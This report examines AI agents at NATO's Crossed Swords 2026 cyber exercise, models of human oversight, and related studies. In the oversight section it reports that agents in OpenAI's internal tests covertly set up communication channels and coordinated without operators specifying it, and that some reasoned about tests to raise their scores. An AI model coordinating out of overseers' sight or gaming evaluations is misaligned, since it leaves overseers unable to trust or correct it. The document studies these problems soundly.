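Participants in Crossed Swords built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for "cyber operations". The public accounts give few other details, and none names a specific task that an agent carried out in Tallinn. The three verbs come from OpenAI, and EconoTimes and Fox and Lion repeat them. Zorz wrote that participants "built and tested" agents, while Tucker wrote that they "built and deployed" them. Both versions are compatible with OpenAI's and probably just shorten it.

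### The parts of an agent

This is general background, and the agents in Tallinn may have worked differently. The agent that sorts a hospital's 400 overnight security alerts, for example, is built around a language model. The model reads and writes text but can't open an alert or look at a calendar by itself. The developer gives it written instructions that cover what counts as a harmless alert, what to record and when to leave the decision to an analyst. The developer also connects it to tools, which are ordinary pieces of software that each do one thing, such as fetching an alert or searching the maintenance calendar.

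The agent then works in a loop. Suppose the first alert is that a computer in radiology restarted at 3 a.m. The model reads its instructions and the alert, then writes a request to search the calendar for that computer. A program outside the model runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model reads the updated text, finds an update scheduled for 3 a.m. and writes a request to mark the alert as explained. The agent then moves on to the next alert.

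Permissions limit what the agent can do with its tools. The hospital might let it read every alert but delete none, and might require an analyst's approval before it disconnects a computer. Building such limits into the program that runs the tools is safer than relying on the instructions alone, because a model that misreads an instruction still can't use an account it doesn't have.

The agent also needs a log of its actions so that an analyst can find out the next day why it closed a particular alert. Finally, the loop needs a stopping condition, or an agent that can't find a calendar entry may keep searching all night. The agent might stop when the queue is empty, an hour has passed or the same search has failed three times.

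OpenAI did not name the model that participants used, but the name would give only a rough idea of what their agents could do, because two teams could build very different agents with the same model. An agent that can only read alerts could at worst write a bad note, while one that can disconnect computers might shut down a scanner in the middle of an examination.

### Building

Building an agent may take only a few hours if someone writes a page of instructions and connects two existing tools, but it could take months if a team has to program new tools. It rarely involves training a new language model, which would take far more time and computing power than a five-day exercise allows.

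Participants in Tallinn built the agents themselves, whereas in 2025 the organisers set up the system for them. The change suggests that the organisers wanted people to learn how agents work as well as how to use them.

It is unclear whether the participants built their agents from scratch or finished ones that instructors had partly prepared, as often happens in short courses. It is also unclear whether they had to write code. A coding requirement would affect who could take part, because Crossed Swords trains command staff as well as technical specialists.

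### Deploying

Deploying an agent means putting it to work in its intended setting. While the developers are still building the hospital's agent, they might run it on last month's alerts, where a wrong answer does no harm. Once they deploy it, it receives tonight's alerts and its mistakes have consequences. It may also run into problems that the old alerts didn't contain, such as a new computer that nobody has added to the calendar.

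The difference is less clear in an exercise, where even the main scenario is fictional. Participants could have deployed their agents in that scenario, where a mistake might mislead the commander or alert the opponent, or in a separate practice area, where a mistake would affect only the lesson.

The public evidence fits either arrangement. OpenAI described a new training component, and Spider's Web reported a separate training track, which sounds more like a practice area. But Kovacs reported that the exercise was introducing agents and Daybreak into "joint cyber and kinetic operations training", which seems closer to the main scenario. That report appeared early in the exercise, so it is better evidence of what the organisers planned than of what participants did.

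EconoTimes reported that participants worked alongside the agents, which suggests that they did more than watch a demonstration. Neither that description nor Zorz's phrase "in Daybreak", which makes Daybreak sound like a place, shows where the agents ran. A model can run on OpenAI's computers while the agent's tools act on a network somewhere else, so participants could have used Daybreak with several set-ups.

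### Evaluating

Evaluating an agent means finding out how well it does its job. Suppose an analyst has checked all 400 of the hospital's alerts by hand and found that 12 need attention. The agent picks out 30 alerts, including 11 of those 12. An analyst relying on the agent would read 30 alerts instead of 400 but miss one that needs attention.

The agent was right about 380 of the 400 alerts, or 95 per cent. An agent that marked every alert as harmless would have been right about 388, or 97 per cent, but would have been useless. A worse agent can therefore get a higher score when accuracy is the only measure. The hospital needs to know how many real problems the agent missed, how serious they were and how many false alarms it raised.

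Agents that work through many steps are even harder to evaluate, because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will get all of ten steps right in only about 60 per cent of attempts, assuming that the errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. Evaluators also need to read the log, because an agent can reach the right answer by doing something it should not have done.

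In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi compared an agent with human experts at planning defensive cyber operations.

There is no public information on how participants in Tallinn evaluated their agents. They may have scored them on prepared tests, or watched them work and discussed what went wrong. No scores or criteria are public, and it is unclear whether anyone compared teams that had agents with teams that did not. The organisers may not have such figures, because people in a training course evaluate agents partly to learn how to do it, and they can learn that without producing a result worth publishing.

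In the same post, OpenAI gave more detail about other work, a review of 27 software projects by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible problems and confirmed 95 per cent of them as genuine. As EconoTimes pointed out, that figure covers models from several companies, and OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own. Fox and Lion added, citing the news site The Defiant, that the review tested source code and not live applications. Still, it is clear what the reviewers counted and who checked their findings, and nothing comparable is public for Crossed Swords.

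### What tasks did the agents have?

The only description OpenAI is reported to have given of the agents' work is "cyber operations", which could cover anything from trying to enter an opponent's network to summarising a document about that network. Tucker's summary line doesn't include the agents' purpose, and Kovacs described the training only as offensive.

At the top of its post, OpenAI said that trusted defenders generally use Daybreak to review software, investigate suspicious activity, validate vulnerabilities, and develop and test fixes. EconoTimes repeated this list in its paragraph on the NCIA and described Crossed Swords separately. Some agents in Tallinn may have done such work, but the list is not evidence that they did. It also fits poorly with a mainly offensive exercise, because every item on it can help to protect one's own systems.

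Kovacs's word "offensive" describes the training, and an agent in offensive training does not have to attack anything. Participants could also have built agents to help an offensive unit read documents, record decisions or brief its commander. Kovacs's report makes it likely that at least some agents supported the attacking side, but it does not establish what they did there or whether the defenders had agents too.

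The list of participants includes threat hunters and forensics specialists, but that doesn't show that they built agents or gave them threat-hunting or forensics work.

Military organisations can describe an agent's role without giving away its methods. In October 2026, DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* reported that Task Force Lexington, a group at US Army Cyber Command, had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, made up of agents. The roles included network analysts and analytic support. "Mapped out" describes a plan, so it is unclear how many of these agents existed. Still, these roles are more informative than "cyber operations" and would be of little use to an attacker.

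OpenAI was much more specific about Poland in the same post. According to EconoTimes, the company reported that the national response team, CERT Polska, had used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they blocked the attacks it had seen. OpenAI may have given more detail here partly because a repaired flaw is safe to discuss, whereas a description of offensive training could reveal how a country's forces work.

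### Alias Robotics

OpenAI may not have been the only AI supplier at the exercise. Alias Robotics, a cybersecurity company from the Basque province of Álava, says it also had a part in it. The local news outlet Alea reported the company's claim on 1 December 2026 in *Alias Roboticsen AA erabili dute NATOren azken ziberdefentsa ariketetan*, based on a note from the company.

Alea's article describes the company's role with three different verbs. In the headline, the exercise "used" the company's AI; in the line below, participants "tested" one of its platforms; and in the body, the company "presented" its technology at Crossed Swords. A company can present a product in a talk or at a stand without anyone using it in the exercise. "Presented" is therefore the weakest claim and the safest to accept, especially since headlines often overstate what the articles report.

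The company says its systems are meant to help security teams identify and analyse cyber threats better, and to automate more of the response. It expects AI to help those teams deal with complex attacks faster and assess situations more accurately, but it did not report achieving these aims in Tallinn. It described its part in the exercise as a collaboration and linked it to training operators, who it said must prepare for increasingly automated threats. That suggests more than a sales role, but Alea gives no account of what operators did with the technology.

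The CCDCOE does not appear to have confirmed this publicly. Alea quotes nobody from the centre and credits it only for a photograph. The evidence for OpenAI's part is better because Kovacs had reported it separately. The evidence for Alias Robotics' part is one article based on one company note.

Alias Robotics' history makes its presence at Crossed Swords plausible. Its *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* says the company took its own language models and its Cybersecurity AI platform, CAI, to Locked Shields 2026 and showed there that they could operate "semi-autonomous defense systems". That is a promotional claim about a different exercise, so it can't show what the company did at Crossed Swords.

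Alias Robotics is also linked to NATO through DIANA, the alliance's programme for young technology companies. The company announced that it would start work in the programme in January 2026, and connected its selection to NATO's need to secure autonomous and uncrewed systems. It also pointed to CAI's first places in several cybersecurity competitions. By September it was one of 15 companies from across the alliance to reach the second phase, which comes with €300,000 in funding, according to El Español's *Las españolas Vig-Sec Drones y Alias Robotics pasan a la segunda fase* (2026). The CCDCOE does not run DIANA, so a place in the programme is not an endorsement by the organisers of Crossed Swords.

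Neither Spider's Web nor Сучу names Alias Robotics as the source of the locally running models they reported, and Alea mentions neither OpenAI nor the training component on agents. Alias Robotics may have supplied the local models, since it has its own models and a military customer might well want to run them on its own computers. But the organisers could just as well have downloaded free models, as they did in 2025.

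### What is public about the agents

The table covers the agents that participants built in the new training component, with a final row for Alias Robotics.

| Question | What is public | Source | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Participants used Daybreak, and locally running models may also have been available | EconoTimes, Fox and Lion and Zorz for Daybreak; Spider's Web for local models | The names and versions of the models |
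| Number of agents | Nothing | None | How many agents there were, and how many people built them |
| Tasks | "Cyber operations" | EconoTimes, Fox and Lion and Zorz, all following OpenAI | Every specific task |
| Red or blue side | Agents were part of offensive training | Kovacs | Which teams had agents, and whether defenders did |
| Degree of autonomy | People worked alongside the agents, and the training stressed human oversight | EconoTimes, following OpenAI | Which steps an agent could take without approval |
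| Test environment | There was a "local environment" as well as Daybreak | Сучу, with a similar report in Spider's Web | Where the agents ran, and whether they acted in the main scenario |
| Results | Participants evaluated the agents | EconoTimes and Fox and Lion, following OpenAI | Criteria, scores, failures and any comparison with teams without agents |
| Second supplier | Alias Robotics presented its AI technology | Alea, from a company note | Whether participants used it, and for what |

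## How were people kept in charge of the agents?

OpenAI stressed human oversight in its account of the exercise but is not reported to have explained how it worked. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people approve, watch, correct or stop what an AI system does. EconoTimes reported that participants worked alongside the agents and that the training emphasised oversight. Zorz wrote that the emphasis was on "keeping humans in charge", a slightly stronger claim, because a person can watch a system without the authority to stop it. Both summarised the same OpenAI post, so they count as one source.

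The CCDCOE does not appear to have added any detail, and no participant seems to have described the arrangements publicly. The closest statement from the organisers is a year older and concerns the 2025 planning assistant, for which Dall and Hladky used the phrase "with human in the loop". That was easy to arrange because the assistant could only write text.

An "emphasis" on oversight could mean that instructors gave a talk about it, or that every agent had to have an approval step. Only the approval step would have restricted what the agents did. It is also unclear who could stop an agent, whether anyone did, and how often people rejected an agent's proposals. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because if people approved every one of several hundred proposals, that would suggest either that the agents were very good or that people had stopped reading the proposals.

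### Three ways to oversee an agent

Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a computer in a hospital's radiology department starts sending data to an address it has never contacted. The hospital's security agent identifies this as a possible break-in.

If a person has to approve each action, the agent sends the night analyst a request with its evidence and waits. The analyst might know that radiology is testing a new backup service, and refuse. This arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", is the best protection against isolating a computer by mistake. But the computer stays connected until the analyst answers, and a real intruder can use that time.

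If an analyst watches and can step in ("human on the loop"), the agent isolates the computer at once and the analyst sees this on a screen. This gives an intruder less time, but the analyst can only correct a mistake after it has begun to cause trouble. This approach works well for actions that are easy to undo, as long as the analyst is looking at the screen and understands what is on it.

The hospital can also set limits in advance and review the results afterwards. It might let the agent isolate up to five office computers a night, but never one that runs a scanner, and have the analyst read the log in the morning. People still make decisions, but before anyone knows the details of the case. If nobody remembered that one "office" computer also controls the pharmacy's refrigerators, the agent may isolate it without breaking any rule.

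A hospital would probably combine them, requiring approval for actions on scanners and setting limits in advance for office machines. Participants in Tallinn could have done something similar. All three arrangements fit "worked alongside", although the third fits less well if people only reviewed the log after the agent had finished.

The right mix depends on what an agent does, and the agents' tasks in Tallinn are undisclosed. Isolating one's own computer is mild because the owner can reconnect it. An action in an opponent's network may be irreversible and may reveal the intruder. The case for having a person approve each action is therefore stronger in offensive work, which has been the larger part of Crossed Swords.

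### When the agent is faster than the person

No working speeds are public for the agents in Tallinn, so these numbers are hypothetical. Suppose an agent proposes 20 actions a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The person can judge two a minute, so the other 18 join a queue. After an hour, 1,080 proposals are waiting, and the person would need nine more hours to clear them even if the agent stopped.

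Whoever runs the agent then has to choose between several unattractive options:

- **Slow the agent down.** At two proposals a minute, the person can judge every one properly, but the agent loses nine tenths of its speed. That may be acceptable for routine work. It is harder to accept during an attack.
- **Add reviewers.** Ten people could keep up, if none of them ever took a break. Each would see only a tenth of the proposals, so a pattern that is obvious across all 20 might escape everybody.
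- **Approve in batches.** If the person judges each minute's 20 proposals together, there are three seconds for each. This is reasonable when the proposals really are alike, such as isolating 20 office computers with the same infection. It goes wrong when the seventeenth computer on the list runs a scanner.

People can also require approval only for the most important actions. If one proposal in ten needs a person's judgement, the reviewer gets two a minute and can just about keep up if the proposals arrive evenly. The other 18 depend on limits set in advance, and someone must have correctly sorted which actions need approval.

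A reviewer can also clear the queue by clicking "approve" without reading. The records would still show that a person had authorised every action, so human approval is weak evidence of control unless it is also clear how long the reviewer had to decide.

### NATO's principles and the lawyers

NATO set out six principles for the responsible use of AI in its first AI strategy, in October 2021, and kept them in the revised strategy of July 2024. In short, they are:

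- **Lawfulness.** Developers and users follow national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** People use judgement and care, and human responsibility for the system is clear.
- **Explainability and traceability.** People can understand the system well enough for its purpose, and can review and check it.
- **Reliability.** The system has a well-defined use, and its owners test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life.
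- **Governability.** People can interact with the system appropriately, detect unintended consequences, and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation.** Developers and users take active steps to reduce unintended bias in the system and its data.

Governability, the principle closest to human oversight, calls for "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, which need not mean that a person approves each action. A hospital could satisfy it under any of the three arrangements as long as someone could notice a problem and shut the agent off. The principles therefore don't settle how much freedom the agents in Tallinn should have had.

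It is also unclear whether the principles formally applied at the exercise. They are commitments by NATO and its members, but the CCDCOE is outside NATO's command structure and some participants came from countries outside the alliance. The organisers may well have followed the principles anyway, but no public account of the exercise links the principles to the training on agents.

Legal advisers already assess planned operations at Crossed Swords, so the lawfulness principle is familiar there. Using legal advisers is ordinary military practice, and the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to make them available to commanders when necessary. According to the CCDCOE, teams in its defensive exercise, Locked Shields, also deal with questions of international law alongside technical attacks.

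Agents make the legal adviser's job harder because a plan may leave many of the steps to the software. A human operator who came across a system in a neutral country, as in the 2019 exercise, could stop and ask. An agent will do so only if someone has told it to or has blocked its access, and if it can tell which country the system belongs to. The adviser can consider doubtful cases as they come up if a person approves each action, but if limits are set in advance, the adviser has to anticipate those cases and check that the limits enforce the legal advice. It is not known whether legal advisers reviewed any of the agents in Tallinn.

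### How US Army Cyber Command adjusts oversight

US Army Cyber Command has been more open about its arrangements. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in Washington in October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). He said staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the command trains it for that role.

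This is a sensible way to extend trust, because the board can let an agent sort alerts on its own while still requiring approval before it disconnects anything. But "human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, and Ceder reported that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If that was the main form of contact, oversight was much looser than the term suggests. An agent working at the hypothetical rate of 20 actions a minute would complete 28,800 between check-ins. The command may also have had closer controls, but the phrase "human in the loop" alone doesn't establish that.

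Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder gives no error rate for the agent's work, and the comparison leaves out the time to check it. If checking took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the officer would still need about two and a half weeks to check the agent's two days of output.

The pressure to loosen oversight comes from attackers who also use AI. In April 2026, Army officials and executives from 14 technology companies discussed a fictional crisis in 2027, in which an opponent's AI kept adapting its attacks on Army networks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reported that Eubank called it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster. He wanted to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy that would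 allow agents more freedom as the danger grew. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should differ between conflict and peacetime.

The idea has some merit, because an analyst who answers after five minutes is too late to stop an intruder who needs two to spread through the hospital's network. But the event was a discussion among executives and officers rather than a detailed simulation, so it can't show that agents would handle the extra freedom well. Such a policy also gives agents the most freedom when people are busiest and a mistake may do the most harm. The board would need evidence from realistic conditions before a crisis, and an exercise such as Crossed Swords would be a good place to gather it.

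### Can agents oversee other agents?

Having agents check each other's work could ease the shortage of human reviewers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. The study used five Claude models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and no military tasks.

In the task with the largest differences, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. A missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

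Nobody could meet both goals. To catch 95 per cent of the cases, the program has to treat at least 27 patients, and even if it discharges the other 73, the average cost is $1,445. The researchers wanted to observe which goal the agents would give up.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and condition about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

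Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in an emergency may each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points.

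Then they tried to close the gap:

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
| Every coding agent is told that it is personally responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Coding agents must report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
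| The manager writes a safety document for the whole team | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One agent becomes safety lead and may change any part of the program | Improvement on most models, but uneven on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 |
| Safety document and safety lead together | The most reliable, with results similar to a single agent's |

The safety lead had a duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it. Making everyone responsible did not have the same effect. An ethics lead outside the team's normal chain of command also helped in separate tests where agents wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, teams with such a lead wrote proposals that scored better on ethics than a single agent's.

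The explanation for the gap is less certain than its size. A Claude model read the transcripts, with information about how each run had ended, and recorded who had tested, noticed or fixed what. The researchers told it to record a behaviour only if it could quote evidence, but the information that patients had died may still have affected what it looked for. In another task, involving a program that recommended news articles, the gap was 12 to 17 points for four models and only 3 for Mythos Preview, and diffusion of responsibility explained it less clearly. The study covered only Claude models, so OpenAI's might behave differently.

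No human supervised the teams while they worked, so the study can't show how well a human supervisor would have done. It does suggest caution about the "add reviewers" option, whether the reviewers are agents or people, because ten reviewers who each see a tenth of an agent's proposals are in much the same position as the eight coding agents. Giving one reviewer responsibility for how all the proposals fit together, and the authority to stop the agent, would probably help. It is unclear whether participants in Tallinn used teams of agents, or whether anyone had such a role.

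### Does oversight still work with the most capable systems?

Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, argues that human control is under serious strain. Her essay came out on 3 November, the second day of Crossed Swords, but is about military AI in general. She takes the term "Promethean gap" from the philosopher Günther Anders, who used it for the distance between what people can build and what they can imagine and answer for.

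She argues that agents can adapt and coordinate faster than institutions can investigate, so oversight happens after the fact. She also argues that responsibility is divided, because the model's developer, the operator, the cloud provider and the public authority each control part of what happens when an agent acts. A human may remain formally responsible without being able to understand the chain of events or interrupt it.

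Her main example comes from OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, where agents found shared infrastructure that let them communicate, and began to coordinate in ways that no operator seems to have specified. Some agents refused to take part. Csernatoni writes that the communication had been visible inside OpenAI since May 2026, but that people understood its significance only after a security alert in July. This is a problem for any arrangement in which a person watches and can step in, because people at OpenAI could see the behaviour but didn't step in for two months. There is no evidence that anything similar happened in Tallinn.

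OpenAI described some of the agents' behaviour as reasoning about the test itself to get a better score. If an agent behaves differently when it expects to be graded, the US Army's approach of having a governance board watch it do routine tasks may reveal little about how it will act unsupervised.

Csernatoni also complains that AI companies have too much power over who examines their systems and on what terms. OpenAI has since opened itself to more outside scrutiny, though not in reply to her. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessment protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This answers part of her complaint, and outsiders had already helped to investigate the incident she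 describes. But the assessors work on site at OpenAI, so they still depend on the company for access, and their work does not give a military operator more time to judge an action.

Army Cyber Command's concern about human speed is a better answer to Csernatoni's argument about pace, although it wasn't a response to her essay either. Keeping a person in every decision is a disadvantage if the attacker doesn't do the same. Csernatoni wants defence establishments to act before coordinated groups of agents enter the chain of command, and Eubank's board, which grants agents freedom one task at a time, fits with that. Csernatoni and Eubank would be more likely to disagree in a crisis, when the "risk acceptance continuum" would allow agents to do more and people would have less time to notice a mistake.

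## What did NATO bodies say they learned, and what have similar trials measured?

No NATO body appears to have published lessons from the 2026 exercise. A month after it ended, the CCDCOE, the exercise directors, the NCIA and the national contingents did not seem to have released any findings about the agents, though a contingent may have posted something in its own language that the international press missed.

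The CCDCOE's public statements are mostly about the exercise's aims. Kovacs reported at the start that the centre was bringing AI agents and Daybreak into offensive training, and the centre wrote about training command staff and technical specialists. There is no sign that the organisers had planned a test with a result to report, although Teige, a newsletter writer, described the exercise on its second day as a test of how AI changes cyber operations.

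The accounts published after the exercise come from companies. OpenAI reported that participants had used Daybreak but is not reported to have said how well it worked. Alias Robotics described what it hopes its product will do. Dylan Browne, the NCIA's general manager, spoke about what the agency expects to learn about costs and procurement, but he was discussing NATO's wider use of the models. Dall and Hladky drew their conclusions about AI from the 2025 planning assistant. No times, scores or error counts are public for the agents in Tallinn.

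Teams at Crossed Swords may still have written up what they learned. Most blue teams in Locked Shields 2025 explained their approach in after-action reports, which researchers later used.

### What would show that the agents helped?

The simplest convincing evidence would come from people doing the same kind of task with and without an agent. Suppose ten forensics teams each search two captured laptops for messages that matter to the mission. The laptops hold different messages but are about equally hard to search. Five teams use an agent on only the first laptop, and the other five use it on only the second, so practice or one unusually good team would be unlikely to explain the result.

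Without an agent, the teams take six hours on average and find nine of the ten important messages. With an agent, the search takes 20 minutes, the team spends three hours checking the results, and together they find eight. The team saves only two hours and 40 minutes, although the supplier could truthfully announce that the agent did a six-hour search in 20 minutes. The team also misses one more message, and the time saved would not make up for that if the message gave the location the soldiers needed.

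The organisers would also have to count harmful actions, such as an agent altering the only copy of the evidence, even when somebody stopped the agent in time. Rare mistakes are difficult to measure in a short exercise. An agent that did something harmful in one run out of ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a problem.

The work of checking an AI's findings is easy to overlook because it comes after the AI has reported them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, described this work for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Somebody has to understand each report and decide whether the vulnerability is real, which takes hours to days, while the repair is usually quick. Better reports take longer to assess, so an improvement in the AI's work can add to the maintainers' workload.

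Someone can do part of the checking before the maintainers see anything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. This spares the maintainers a lot of work, but a fair comparison has to include the effort spent on filtering.

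The same applies to military planning. DVIDS's *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, an American military report, describes AI tools that helped organise data and made defence plans quicker to write. Soldiers reviewed all the output, so the time they spent on review would count too.

### A study of AI-written defence plans

The most similar study with measurements is *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, which Sarjakivi and Panu Moilanen of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland published in February 2026. Sarjakivi led the Finnish blue team that won Locked Shields in 2022. The study used Locked Shields 2025, in which 17 blue teams received the same scenario, rules and operation order. The order gives a team its mission, and the team then writes a plan for carrying it out.

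Sarjakivi and Moilanen built five agents to write such plans:

- Agent 1 had a simple instruction.
- Agent 2 had a more careful instruction that followed published advice.
- Agent 3 could also search a store of documents, much like the planning assistant at Crossed Swords in 2025.
- Agent 4 also had relevant background that the researchers had picked out by hand and put directly into its instructions.
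- Agent 5 took agent 4's answer and tried to improve it with a war-gaming tool, which looks for weaknesses by projecting how the enemy might respond.

The researchers tried each agent with three language models: GPT-5, which was OpenAI's best at the time, and two that users could run on their own hardware, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. They ran each of the 15 combinations three times and kept the most comprehensive and coherent answer. Three experts who had led their countries' Locked Shields teams scored the 15 plans from 1 to 10 and judged whether each plan was executable, put the right things first and assigned people sensibly.

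Agent 4 did best, scoring 7 out of 10 for its plan and 80 per cent for executability. When it used GPT-5, the experts also gave it full marks for deciding what to defend first. All the other agents invented some of the systems they were supposed to defend or left some out, which is a serious error because a system missing from the plan would go unguarded.

A more complex setup did not always help. When agent 5 tried to improve agent 4's plan, it concentrated on technical details, some of them invented, and lost the complete list of what to defend. The researchers suspected that it had too much material to handle and had lost track of the original task.

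The agents were much worse at deciding how many people a team needed. On average they chose teams 85 per cent smaller than the real ones. Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggested that the models had learned from older descriptions of Locked Shields, since the number of team members had grown more than tenfold in ten years. High-performing teams were 23 per cent smaller than average, so the real teams may also have been larger than necessary, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

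Fourteen of the agents' 15 plans also had little hierarchy, while over 81 per cent of the real teams had several layers of command. This may follow from the first mistake, because one leader can manage a team of 15 much more easily than a team of 100.

### How far do these results go?

The experts' scores are a reasonable first measure of whether the plans were usable, but they don't show that AI planned better than people. The researchers did not have the human teams' plans, so the experts never scored them, and a 7 might be better or worse than a typical blue team would have got. The researchers could compare only the main decisions, which they took from the after-action reports. Teams write those reports knowing how the exercise went, so the reports may not describe exactly what the teams had planned.

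Keeping the best of three answers probably raised the scores too. If an agent's three plans deserved 4, 5 and 7, keeping the best would give it a 7, but a commander who ran it once could expect a little over 5. Sarjakivi and Moilanen reported that answers varied a lot between runs, so the gap could matter. A commander could run the agent three times, but then someone would have to read all three plans.

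The study also had only three expert raters, so if one changed a "yes" to a "no", a plan's rating on that question would fall by 33 points. However, the researchers found the raters' judgements fairly consistent.

Sarjakivi and Moilanen concluded that agents can "significantly accelerate" planning, but the method they describe did not include timing the agents, the experts or the human teams. Their conclusion is plausible, as it was for the 2025 trial at Crossed Swords. The study gives a better idea of what people would have to check, starting with invented systems and unrealistic team sizes.

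The results also depend on models from 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable ones. A repeat with current models might well produce better plans, but it would have the same problems with method unless it also included the missing human plans and measured how long anyone took.

The CCDCOE organises both Crossed Swords and the exercise in the study, and both involve military teams in a fictional conflict. But the agents in the study had a narrower job than "cyber operations" and never had to deal with the consequences of their plans.

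| | The planning study | The agents at Crossed Swords 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Planning a defence | "Cyber operations", within mainly offensive training |
| Who built the agents | Researchers | Participants |
| When the agents worked | After the exercise | During the exercise |
| Action on a network | None, only written plans | Undisclosed |
| Comparison with people | Main decisions of the Locked Shields 2025 teams | None public |

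The study is therefore more informative about the 2025 planning assistant than about the 2026 agents. Even for planning, it would be harder to repeat at Crossed Swords. Locked Shields gives many teams the same problem, so researchers can see how much human plans differ. The two cyber headquarters at Crossed Swords in 2025 served different fictional nations, so their plans might have differed because of the nations' situations rather than the planners or their tools.

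### AI at Locked Shields 2026

Participants also tried AI around the 2026 edition of Locked Shields. *Inside Locked Shields 2026*, a post on the user forum of the software company Dynatrace, covers lessons in blue-team defence and experiments with AI. It reports that Mauno Pihelgas and Raido Karro took part in the Partners' Run, which the CCDCOE organised in March 2026, about a month before the main exercise.

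A participant's account can show what a team tried and what annoyed it. It is weaker evidence of how much AI changed the result, because a team that defended its network well with AI might have done just as well without it. Alias Robotics' promotional claim about its systems at the same exercise is even weaker evidence of AI's effect.

The CCDCOE does not appear to have published a measurement of AI's effect on the 2026 teams. It is well placed to make one, because the teams face similar attacks on similar systems. But teams that choose to use AI may also have more money or more experienced staff, so comparing their scores with everyone else's would not isolate AI's effect. The organisers would have to decide at random which teams could use an agent, and countries that had spent months preparing to win might object.

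### The review by ENISA and CERT-EU

The review by ENISA and CERT-EU has firmer numbers but measured something different. CERT-EU had a practical reason to take part. Its April 2026 paper, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, reported that vulnerabilities in internet-facing software had been the most damaging way into EU bodies for two years running, and argued that defenders could gain ground by using AI systematically.

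According to Mirko Zorz, the two organisations reviewed 27 software projects with several advanced models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as the Codex security plug-in. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95 per cent as real, which works out at 84.

Four rejections out of 88 is a good result, partly because the maintainers know the code and have little reason to accept imaginary problems. It is also far better than the earlier period Stenberg described, when curl received AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened.

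The 95 per cent confirmation rate is the share of assessed issues that turned out to be genuine. It doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed. The review would have found 84 per cent of the flaws if the 27 projects had contained 100 in total, but about 8 per cent if they had contained 1,000, and the confirmation rate would be the same in both cases.

To estimate how many flaws the models missed, researchers could test the models on code they had not seen that contains known vulnerabilities. They could also ask experts to search some of the same projects independently and count the flaws the models had overlooked. Experts miss flaws too, so that count would be a minimum.

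It is also unclear how many issues the models raised before the maintainers assessed these 88. If reviewers had already discarded hundreds of false alarms, the 95 per cent figure would partly reflect their work. Filtering made a large difference in the pilot Wolf and Cochran described, although the European review may have needed far less of it.

An issue can also be real without being dangerous. Stenberg distinguishes ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, and says AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. For example, a program that crashes when its owner types a strange command has a bug, but if a stranger can crash it over the internet, it probably has a vulnerability. So the number of confirmed issues is only a rough guide to how much safer the software became.

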